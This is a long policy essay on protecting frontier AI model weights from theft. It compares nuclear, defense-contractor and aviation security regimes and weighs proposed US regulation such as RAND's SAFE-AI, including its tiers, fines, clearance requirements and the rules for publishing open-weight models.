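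Anonymity is also harder to preserve among so few companies, since a detail about the chips or software involved could identify the victim. Laboratories would probably share hostile server addresses and deceptive emails readily, since these reveal little about their own defenses. They would be much slower to admit that someone had accessed the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about the cryptographic weaknesses they had found, but neither had to admit to a security failure.

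Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 act added an explicit exemption, which doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. Laboratories could therefore tell each other how an intruder got in, but they would need to be more careful about sharing lists of suspicious customers or agreeing to refuse them service. Agreeing to delay new models during a discussion of security would be even riskier.

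### What a regulator should see

Laboratories will tell each other less if a regulator can read everything they share. Aviation handles this problem by having people report to an agency that can't punish them. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported hazards and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before it publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

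A similar division would suit AI laboratories. They could share technical signs of attacks and details of failed ones through a body with no enforcement role, but would have to tell the regulator promptly about any suspected access to the weights. The regulator could then check whether other laboratories had the same weakness. It might need to delay warning every laboratory while investigators watched the intruder, because the intruder could see the warning too.

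The 2022 act bars regulators from basing enforcement on what a company's mandatory report contains. A rule for AI laboratories could follow this model, but it should protect only the report. An inspector who found the same weakness independently should still be able to order a repair or seek a fine. Otherwise, a laboratory could escape the consequences of years of neglect by reporting the weakness the day before an inspection.

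## Dividing the work between laboratories and government

Warnings are one of several kinds of help that only a government can give. A laboratory can build shielded rooms and restrict access to its weights, but it can't intercept a foreign spy agency's messages or arrest its officers. Two existing arrangements split security work between companies and the state. Defense contractors keep government secrets in their own buildings under official inspection, and nuclear plant operators defend their sites against attackers up to a set strength.

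### What only a state can do

| Task | Why a laboratory can't do it alone | What limits the government |
|---|---|---|
| Learning foreign spies' plans | It can't legally intercept their messages | Other targets compete for attention, and the results are secret |
| Deep background checks | It can't search intelligence files | Backlogs, and clearances that normally require citizenship |
| Attack tests that imitate a foreign service | It doesn't know the service's secret methods | Too few skilled testers |
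| Counterintelligence | It can't wiretap or arrest suspects | Investigators must first know whom to watch |
| Retaliation | Federal law bars it from hacking the thief, and it can't impose sanctions | A foreign state may accept the punishment |

American spy agencies decide what to collect partly from a ranked list, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. Mitch and colleagues suggest making sure that threats to AI laboratories have an appropriate place on it. If the agencies aren't looking for such threats, they will have very few warnings to share, even with better channels for sharing them.

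Retaliation has a mixed record, and a government can't punish a theft that nobody has noticed. In September 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, China agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The security firm FireEye recorded a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun more than a year earlier, and by 2018 American officials said China was breaking the agreement.

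Background checks are a more practical form of help. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" in their draft SL5 standard. They suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or a new law. Mitch and colleagues describe three versions of government vetting:

- Full security clearances for people in sensitive jobs, with continuous checks of criminal, financial and terrorism records afterward. These people would have to be US citizens.
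- A partial investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without a formal clearance. It could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
- A name check against security databases, after which the laboratory learns only whether the person passed.

Name checks are the cheapest way to screen staff. Chemical plants had to check staff against a terrorism watchlist until their security rules lapsed in 2023, and the program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. But databases contain mistakes, and spies are rare. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees, two of them spies, and a check that catches half of all spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 20 innocent people. A failed check should therefore lead to an investigation, not an automatic dismissal.

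Government attack tests could show a laboratory how well it would withstand a foreign intelligence service. Private testers usually work for two or three months, according to Mitch and colleagues, while a CISA team once spent eight months imitating a foreign state inside a federal agency's network. Some government teams also use classified intelligence about foreign methods. The NSA and CISA already test defense contractors and infrastructure companies for free. But skilled testers are hard to keep, and CISA lost some of its team in early 2025. Laboratories may also fear that a test will expose their trade secrets or lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders.

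### Contractors that keep state secrets

The National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush established in 1993, covers private companies that handle classified information. To join, a company must be sponsored by a government agency or an existing contractor, and the company must need the information for its work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the company's ownership for foreign influence and clears its senior managers. The company appoints security staff, trains employees and watches for insider threats. Employees can see particular information only if they have a clearance and need the information for their work. DCSA inspects the site and can withdraw the company's clearance, which would end its classified work.

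This is close to what some people want for AI. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes leaving low-risk models unregulated but putting the most dangerous ones in government-audited data centers, staffed by people with security clearances. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, would also treat these models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

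Current law would not easily allow that. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and a laboratory's weights belong to the laboratory. Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats some of it as secret even if a private person discovers it. Congress could write a similar rule for weights. Without one, the program would cover only models that a laboratory built or ran under a classified contract.

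The program also depends on having enough inspectors. It covers more than 10,000 sites, and the Government Accountability Office found that DCSA's predecessor could not review about 60 percent of them in fiscal year 2016. Official estimates put contractors' costs at roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in the 2010s, or about $100,000 per site. Many of those sites hold no secret material, so the average is a poor estimate of what it would cost to protect an AI data center.

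Clearances don't stop every insider. Harold Martin, a cleared contractor who worked at the NSA, took secret material home for about two decades. Agents who searched his property in 2016 found about 50 terabytes of data, 25 times the size of a trillion-parameter model, though officials never established how much of it was classified.

In 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including plans for a submarine-launched missile. The files were on the contractor's unclassified network, where the program's stricter rules did not apply. A spare copy of a model's weights on an ordinary server would be exposed in the same way.

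### The nuclear design basis threat

American nuclear plants employ their own armed guards. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets security rules inside a plant's boundaries, while the Department of Homeland Security coordinates the wider government response. The NRC's rules rely on a design basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat.

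The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) defines a design basis threat as the largest threat that a private guard force "can reasonably be expected to defend" against. It includes several groups attacking at once, attackers willing to die, help from insiders, and cyberattacks. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret, but people in the industry with security clearances can see them. The NRC reviews the threat regularly with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and it can update the secret details without rewriting the public rule.

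The NRC attributes the limit to legal restrictions on the weapons that private guards can use, not to cost, which the law forbids it to consider when deciding what level of protection is adequate. It also decided not to require plants to defend against air attacks, because it considered airport and airline security better protection.

An older rule excuses nuclear plants from taking measures specifically against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967)). It was adopted amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. But the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, regardless of who sent them. The NRC says that an attacker stronger than the design basis threat is not necessarily an "enemy" under the 1967 rule.

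Nuclear plants prove their defenses in staged attacks, normally every three years. NRC inspectors study the site and work with members of US Special Operations Command to plan attacks on its weak points. A mock force with simulated weapons then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. One set of guards fights the mock force while another continues to protect the plant.

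By 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tested 57 plants, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand, according to Lyman (2026) in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* shows a much better record in 2025. The defense was effective in 30 of 33 exercises at 18 sites, marginal in one and ineffective in two. From 2018 to 2025, it was ineffective in an average of one exercise a year.

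Lyman, a longtime NRC critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists, agrees that security has improved significantly but says that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. The plants know when an exercise is coming, so the results probably show them at their best.

Computer security looks weaker than physical security at nuclear power plants. It accounted for 41 of the 61 problems that inspectors found there in 2025, although 59 of the 61 were of very low significance. Total findings, including those at fuel facilities, fell by 48 percent from 2024. But a government shutdown interrupted inspections, and in June 2025 the NRC told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items, so the drop doesn't prove that plants became more secure.

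### A weaker test after 2028

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to have plants run the staged attacks themselves, with the NRC observing, after the current three-year cycle. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that routine security inspections will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Computer security inspections will take place every three years instead of every two, although they turn up the most problems.

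The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes the change as a way to focus on what matters most while using about half the resources. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that plants know their buildings best and could make the exercises more realistic. The NRC will still choose the target, but it will stop labeling results "effective" or "ineffective". Groom thinks those labels encouraged plants to care more about winning than learning.

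Lyman objects that a company running its own test can make it easier for the defenders. David Orrik, who led the government's tests in the 1990s, called a similar industry proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Groom's point about realism justifies having plant staff help plan a mock attack, but not putting them in charge of it. Without a published result, Congress and the public will find it harder to tell whether security is getting worse.

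The Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further in June and proposed looser rules on guards, computer security and staff testing. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that these changes would save a net total of about $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry.

### A design basis threat for weights

Applied to AI, a design basis threat would specify which attackers a laboratory has to stop. Anthropic now decides this itself, by declaring some attackers out of scope. A regulator could instead require laboratories to defeat, for example, attacks up to the level of a routine state operation (OC4 on RAND's scale) and make federal agencies responsible for helping against stronger attacks. Security staff with clearances at each laboratory could read the secret details of the threat.

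Congress should not copy the 1967 rule into such a law, because it would excuse laboratories from defending against foreign governments, the attackers that matter most here. States often use ordinary methods, as North Korea did against Bangladesh Bank, and a laboratory can be expected to stop those methods whoever uses them.

The nuclear rules on theft are a closer parallel to weight security than the rules on sabotage. Two American fuel facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle material suitable for weapons and must be able to stop thieves as well as saboteurs. The NRC relaxes these requirements for material that is hard to steal or use. It exempted Duke Energy from several of them for four test fuel assemblies that contained plutonium. Each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and a thief would have needed many of them and an elaborate process to make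 a bomb. The EU follows the same logic in exempting models that have been overtaken by freely available ones.

But the nuclear arrangement relies on the police or the military responding during an attack, which they can do because a gun battle at a reactor is obvious. A theft of weights can be over before anyone notices, so the government has to do its share of the work beforehand, through vetting, testing and intelligence.

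The NRC has refused to draw a fixed line between a nuclear plant's responsibilities and the government's, and prefers that everyone plan together. That may work when police, soldiers and guards would all respond to the same attack. For model weights, it could leave no one responsible for stopping the strongest attackers. A law should specify which agency must help laboratories, and Congress would have to fund that agency's staff.

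### Foreign researchers and secrecy

Brundage argues that requiring clearances for everyone would be unworkable because laboratories rely on so many foreign citizens. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) also has a large backlog of clearance investigations, and in early 2025 a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average.

The clearance requirement could be much narrower. Most researchers can work with a model without being able to copy it, so only the few people who could move the weights or change their protections would need full clearances. Foreign colleagues could undergo the partial investigation instead. Some talented people would still lose access to certain jobs, and a check on someone who grew up abroad may reveal little.

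If the government classified models and methods, it would slow research and might prevent university researchers from studying them. Employees who reported a danger could face prosecution, and officials could use classification to hide their own mistakes.

Most of this harm would come from classifying whole models, and protecting the weights does not require that. A laboratory could keep its weights and the details of its defenses secret while publishing how its models behave in safety tests. The NRC is a partial precedent, because it publishes how many security problems it finds but withholds details that would help an attacker.

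### Power over the strongest models

Security rules that protect a powerful model from foreign spies could also limit access to very few Americans. In 2025 Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, argued that leaders with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to seize power, because they would need the cooperation of fewer soldiers and officials. If a president controlled the security clearances, the data centers and the best models, fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order.

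Recent events give this objection some weight. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by people at SentinelOne, a security company that employed Chris Krebs. As head of CISA, Krebs had contradicted Trump's claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic also followed a dispute with the company. If laboratories needed clearances to operate, an administration could threaten a whole company by withdrawing its clearances.

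Poor security could concentrate power too, if a foreign government or a group of insiders stole the model. A better answer to the concern about concentrated power is to have the government check security without controlling the weights. The NRC rejected proposals for federal guards at nuclear plants, partly because two sets of employees under different commands could make a reactor less safe. Laboratories could similarly keep running their own security. A law could let people appeal a refused clearance to an independent panel, require reports to Congress, and forbid security agencies from using a model they were only supposed to test. These protections would be weakest in an emergency, when a president would have the most reason to override them.

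### The government's own breaches

Agencies that would help protect the laboratories have lost their own secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people. The records included security clearance applications, which detail applicants' families, finances and foreign contacts. Similar records on AI researchers would help a spy service decide whom to bribe or threaten.

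In December 2024, the Treasury disclosed that Chinese state hackers had stolen a key from BeyondTrust, one of its software suppliers, and used it to reach employees' computers and unclassified documents. Four months later, the OCC, a bank regulator, reported an intrusion into its email.

Those systems were unclassified, so they don't show how well the government would guard a copy of the weights. A 2016 theft from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is more relevant. An employee copied many of the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network. The CIA's internal review put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. The review concluded that if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the CIA might still not have known.

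Governments do keep some things safe. Brundage cites nuclear weapons, which terrorists have never stolen and used despite obvious reasons to try. But guards can detect a missing weapon by counting, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. The breaches are another reason not to give agencies copies of the weights or large files on laboratory staff. They are a weaker argument against attack tests, which an agency can carry out at the laboratory without taking anything away.

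### Cooperation so far

Most published cooperation concerns what models can do, not how well laboratories guard them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both have also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another technique, could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse.

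Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, shows how a laboratory and the government can combine what they know. The agency knows which nuclear facts are dangerous but can't tell most Anthropic staff. Together they built a filter that distinguished harmful questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

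Cooperation on protecting weights has mostly produced advice. In 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published voluntary guidance on running AI systems securely. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 through SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found no detailed standard for several important ones, including regular attempts to steal a company's own weights as a test. The SL5 draft is also voluntary. A nonprofit wrote it, with contributions from the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

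The classified tests under the June 2026 executive order measure how well models can hack, not whether a thief could steal their weights. Neither the laboratories nor the agencies appear to have published results from any test in which the government tried to steal a frontier model's weights, so outsiders can't tell whether one has ever taken place.

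## Comparing complete regimes for weight security

A law on weight security would have to combine standards, inspections, penalties and government help. In their 2025 RAND study, Mitch and colleagues outline four ways to do this, from a mandatory federal program to voluntary cooperation.

### Four regimes and their ratings

| Regime | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
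|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes developers of high-risk models meet standards, and a regulator can fine them | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers must meet standards before federal agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of laboratories writes standards, accredits auditors and lists certified models | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
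| Self-regulation with cooperation | Laboratories choose their own practices, and the government offers intelligence, attack tests and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The study draws on American rules for the power grid, nuclear and chemical plants, government contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. Mitch and colleagues also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Some federal officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration had just taken office, and relatively few interviewees worked at AI labs.

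The ratings are the researchers' judgments. They acknowledge that they could not tell which approach produces the best security, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are. Much of the ranking follows from how easily a laboratory could stay out of each regime, and only the first would apply to one that didn't want to join.

The "high" security rating for government enforcement is also relative. The study suggests that this regime's requirements could roughly match SL3 and SL4, which don't cover top-priority state operations. Authorization for federal use is the only regime with an SL5 tier, which applies only to models that handle secret government data.

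That regime would extend FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP has had trouble keeping up with applications, and some agencies have used unapproved services while they waited. A developer would also choose its own assessor, as shops do under the payment card industry's security standard.

### The SAFE-AI plan

Mitch and colleagues call their hypothetical version of government enforcement SAFE-AI. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's AI center, CAISI, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its main decisions. Developers would register each model and report how much computation they used to train it, and that amount would determine the model's tier.

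| Tier | Operations used in training | Security required | How the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Baseline controls, plus protection against state attackers | Regular audits, government attack tests, continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> | Baseline controls | Yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10<sup>23</sup> | Baseline controls | The developer certifies its own compliance |

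SAFE-AI would give laboratories 72 hours to report a significant incident. Unauthorized access would count even if nobody had been hurt, which would close the main gap in the state AI laws' reporting rules. Laboratories would also report quarterly figures on lesser incidents and how quickly they detected them. Hackers from the NSA or CISA could test the defenses of the most dangerous models, and employees could report violations confidentially.

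A laboratory that failed an inspection would first get a plan for fixing the problem, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. Fines would follow only if it missed the deadline. They would start at $100,000 for violations such as a late incident report and could reach $10 million for repeatedly failing to install core controls. The fine for a critical violation, such as willful negligence, would be at least $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the laboratory fixed it. The regulator could also halt training or releases and name the laboratory publicly.

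The study lists "compromised sensitive systems" as an example of a critical violation, which could discourage a laboratory from reporting a theft. The repair period reduces this problem, because a laboratory that promptly reported the theft and fixed the weakness would normally avoid a fine. A law should make this explicit.

### A fine for a $20 billion laboratory

Suppose a laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue leaves a critical violation open for 60 days after its deadline. It would owe $10 million plus $5 million for each of the 60 days, or $310 million. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping fines at, for example, 2 percent of annual revenue. The laboratory would reach that cap, $400 million, on day 78, and further delay would not increase the fine.

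| Law | Most the same laboratory could owe |
|---|---|
| New York and Illinois AI laws, for one repeat violation | $3 million |
| Power grid rules, for one violation lasting 60 days | $95 million |
| National bank rules, for one violation lasting 60 days | $151 million |
| SAFE-AI after 60 days | $310 million |
| SAFE-AI's cap | $400 million |
| EU AI Act, at 3 percent of revenue | $600 million |
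| EU privacy law, at 4 percent of revenue | $800 million |

For comparison, the grid and bank figures apply each law's maximum daily fine to the laboratory, though neither law covers it. Actual fines under these laws have usually been far below the maximum.

SAFE-AI's $310 million fine is large by these standards, but it is less than six days' revenue for the laboratory, which takes in about $55 million a day. Anthropic's growth gives some idea of what a delay could cost. Its revenue rose by 45 percent, or about $5.2 billion, in a single quarter, to $16.8 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). If security work had delayed this growth by one month, Anthropic would have taken in roughly $1.7 billion less that quarter. A 2 percent cap would be only about $1.3 billion, even with a full year of revenue at the third quarter's pace.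 Revenue isn't profit, though, and few security measures would stall a whole company.

For a company growing this fast, a cap based on the previous year's revenue could be several times lower than one based on current sales. State AI laws use the previous year's revenue to define a large developer.

SAFE-AI's fines would do more to enforce repairs than to deter neglect. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a fine that was sure to be imposed had to exceed $330 million before the laboratory would choose the level of security that was best for society. SAFE-AI's fine would pass that amount on day 65. But a laboratory could save money on security until an inspector found the problem, then fix it within 30 days and pay no fine. Frequent inspections would therefore matter more than a higher cap.

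Stopping all of the laboratory's sales would cost it about 11 times as much per day as the fine. Companies take this kind of power seriously. Anthropic, for example, warned prospective investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). After the June export order, a law should require the regulator to state which rule the laboratory broke and what would end the suspension, and let the laboratory appeal quickly to a court.

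### Which companies to cover

SAFE-AI's tiers use training computation as a proxy for danger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it is becoming a poor one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, models trained to reason at length before answering. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Such models also improve when they get more computing power to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

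Computation is also hard to count. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and they restart training runs that fail. A law would have to specify whether that computation counts, and states might set different rules. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A regulator can track spending more easily than technical details. The rule could also protect research secrets and cover insider threats, which aren't specific to any one model. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related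 companies as one.

A spending threshold of $1 billion a year could miss a company that trains a dangerous model for less, which DeepSeek's reported costs suggest is possible. It could also miss a company that holds a copy of someone else's model but does no research. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading firms.

The two triggers work better together. Spending could determine which companies must register and admit inspectors, while a model's abilities determine how well they must protect it. A smaller company would also be covered if it held a model with the same dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that basing coverage on dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them. The law could avoid this by requiring strong protection for every new frontier model at a covered company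 until government tests show that the model doesn't need it.

The official infrastructure sectors are too broad to be a good model for a law on weight security. The Mercatus Center brief cites a 2020 proposal from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created, for a much shorter list of "systemically important" infrastructure, and a law on weights should be similarly selective.

### Detailed rules or required results

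SAFE-AI would combine prescriptive and outcome-based standards. The prescriptive baseline would specify which controls to install and how. Beyond that baseline, a laboratory would have to keep sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering its weights, but could choose how to do so.

That wording is too strict, so the rule should specify an attacker of limited strength, as nuclear security rules do. The freedom to choose methods is still useful. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. Requiring a perimeter fence there would be expensive and pointless, but a lock on the building would work.

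A regulator could build the baseline from existing federal standards. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that RAND's SL3 already calls for a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, or an equivalent, and that SL4 calls for federal standards for high-impact systems. These standards don't cover everything that matters for weights, such as limits on outgoing data, but they could take effect while specialists worked on the rest.

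Shielded buildings and new chips need a longer schedule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights, then face stricter and more detailed duties as models become more dangerous. Disclosure is a sensible first step, but a law should also set dates for the later duties. Otherwise companies would have no firm reason to start work on the buildings and chips early enough.

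Outdated standards are a risk under any regulator. Besides the grid's long delays, the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants considered the standards irrelevant. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is trying to speed up its work on AI by publishing early "zero drafts", but Mitch and colleagues warn that haste could lock in methods before anyone knows which work best.

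Regulators would limit the damage if they made results binding and methods optional, as Sahin and colleagues recommend for the grid. The payment card industry's standard already lets companies use a different control if they can show that it meets the same objective. Attack tests would also help, because testers can use a new technique as soon as they learn it, without waiting for a standard to change.

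### Cloud hosts and foreign developers

A rule that applied only to developers would not cover weights on rented cloud servers, where a weakness at one host could expose several laboratories' models. SAFE-AI would have the top two tiers of developers examine their suppliers for weaknesses, but a laboratory may have little power to make a large cloud company change its buildings or admit inspectors. The law should apply to anyone who stores or runs protected weights, and the developer should be responsible for knowing where every copy is.

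Cloud companies could also help the government find models that no regulator knows about. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes requiring American companies to report large data centers, frontier training runs, and large jobs they run for foreign customers in data centers they own abroad. These reports would show that someone might be training a powerful model, but not whether the weights were secure afterward.

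American inspectors can't enter a laboratory in Beijing, and it would make no sense to ask a Chinese company to protect its weights from the Chinese government. The law could still cover foreign developers' weights in the United States and American developers' copies abroad. Covering copies abroad matters more, because a developer could otherwise move a copy to a country with weaker rules. Allied governments could agree to accept each other's inspections if those inspections tested defenses against the same kind of attacker.

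### Weights a developer wants to publish

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should still have to guard them until release, since it may change its mind after testing. Once the weights are public, the duty to keep them secret should end, though the developer would still need to protect the official copy from tampering.

It is harder to decide whether a developer may publish weights that it would otherwise have to protect from foreign states. A law that required SL4 for a model but let its developer publish the weights would be hard to defend, because developers could legally avoid the cost of security by publishing, and those states would get the model for free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the risks of stolen and published weights as broadly similar, although stolen ones might come without any safeguards.

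*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions alone move the danger to places that are harder to see and govern, for example when users switch to services in other countries. This is a good argument against restricting a model when similar ones are already available. It is weaker for the first model with a dangerous ability, because users have nothing equivalent to switch to.

Controls at cloud companies are a partial alternative. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) relays the argument that most people will access the largest open-weight models through specialized providers, which can verify customers, keep records and limit use. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Such controls could stop many criminals, but not a state with its own data center.

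The simplest consistent rule would apply the same test to theft and publication. While a model had a dangerous ability that no open-weight model could match, its developer would have to secure the weights and could not publish them. Both restrictions would end when an open-weight model matched that ability, which at the current pace would often take less than a year.

This rule would have the awkward effect of letting American developers release such a model only after someone beyond the law's reach had published an equal one. The ban on publishing should therefore also expire after a set period, unless the regulator shows that defenders need more time. Even then, outside researchers would wait longer to study the model, and defenders without access to the best closed models would wait longer for a substitute.

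### Speed against China

Stricter security could slow American laboratories without slowing Chinese ones. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that tighter Western regulation could help competitors in less regulated places (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that a theft could erase "potentially years" of the United States' lead. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to ten months, which suggests that the loss would be months rather than years, unless the thief took an unreleased model far ahead of its rivals.

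As a rough comparison of the two effects, suppose a laboratory is six months ahead, a theft would wipe out its whole lead, and a security rule would delay it by one month. To protect the lead on average, the rule would have to reduce the chance of a theft by at least about 17 percentage points. The minimum would be 10 points with a ten-month lead and 25 with a four-month lead.

In the Gordon-Loeb example, the extra spending reduced the chance of a breach by about 7.5 percentage points. With a six-month lead, that reduction would justify a delay of about two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in August. The real reduction could be much larger, because a determined state might have far more than an 11 percent chance of success against today's defenses. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, which could justify a longer delay.

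The competitiveness objection is therefore a good reason to avoid security measures that cause delays but add little protection, such as requiring full clearances for every researcher. It is much weaker against measures whose main cost is money. A mandate would also impose the delays on all American laboratories, though it could not slow Chinese ones.

### Small firms and incumbents

Security rules often burden small companies the most. Small health care providers have struggled with the risk assessments that federal privacy rules require, and many defense startups with fewer than 50 employees see security requirements as a serious barrier to government work.

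SAFE-AI could repeat this mistake in its third and lowest tier. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline controls could match SL3, and even developers of third-tier models would have to meet the baseline. Those models take less computation to train than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A small startup would need about as much security as the leading laboratories have now, to protect models that nobody needs to steal because anyone can download far better ones. Congress could drop the third tier and exempt any second-tier model that freely available ones had surpassed.

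A small company that holds a very dangerous model should get no exemption, since a thief would gain as much from stealing that model as from stealing a large company's. The small company could rent space in a data center that already meets the standard, and the government could offer it free penetration tests and training, as it does for some defense contractors.

Large laboratories might also shape the rules in their own favor. They could ask for expensive measures that new competitors can't afford, or for weak ones that they already meet. A federal review found that the security standards written by the power industry left out some practices recommended by the government's standards body. Industry certification for AI would carry the same risk, because the consortium would need to keep its members.

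A regulator can't exclude the laboratories, because it needs their engineers to explain which security measures would work. It could consult them about methods but keep the final vote and decide for itself which attackers the laboratories must defend against. It could also publish their comments so that smaller companies and outside specialists could challenge them. An incumbent would then have to explain in public why a cheaper measure was not good enough, or why a stronger one was unnecessary.
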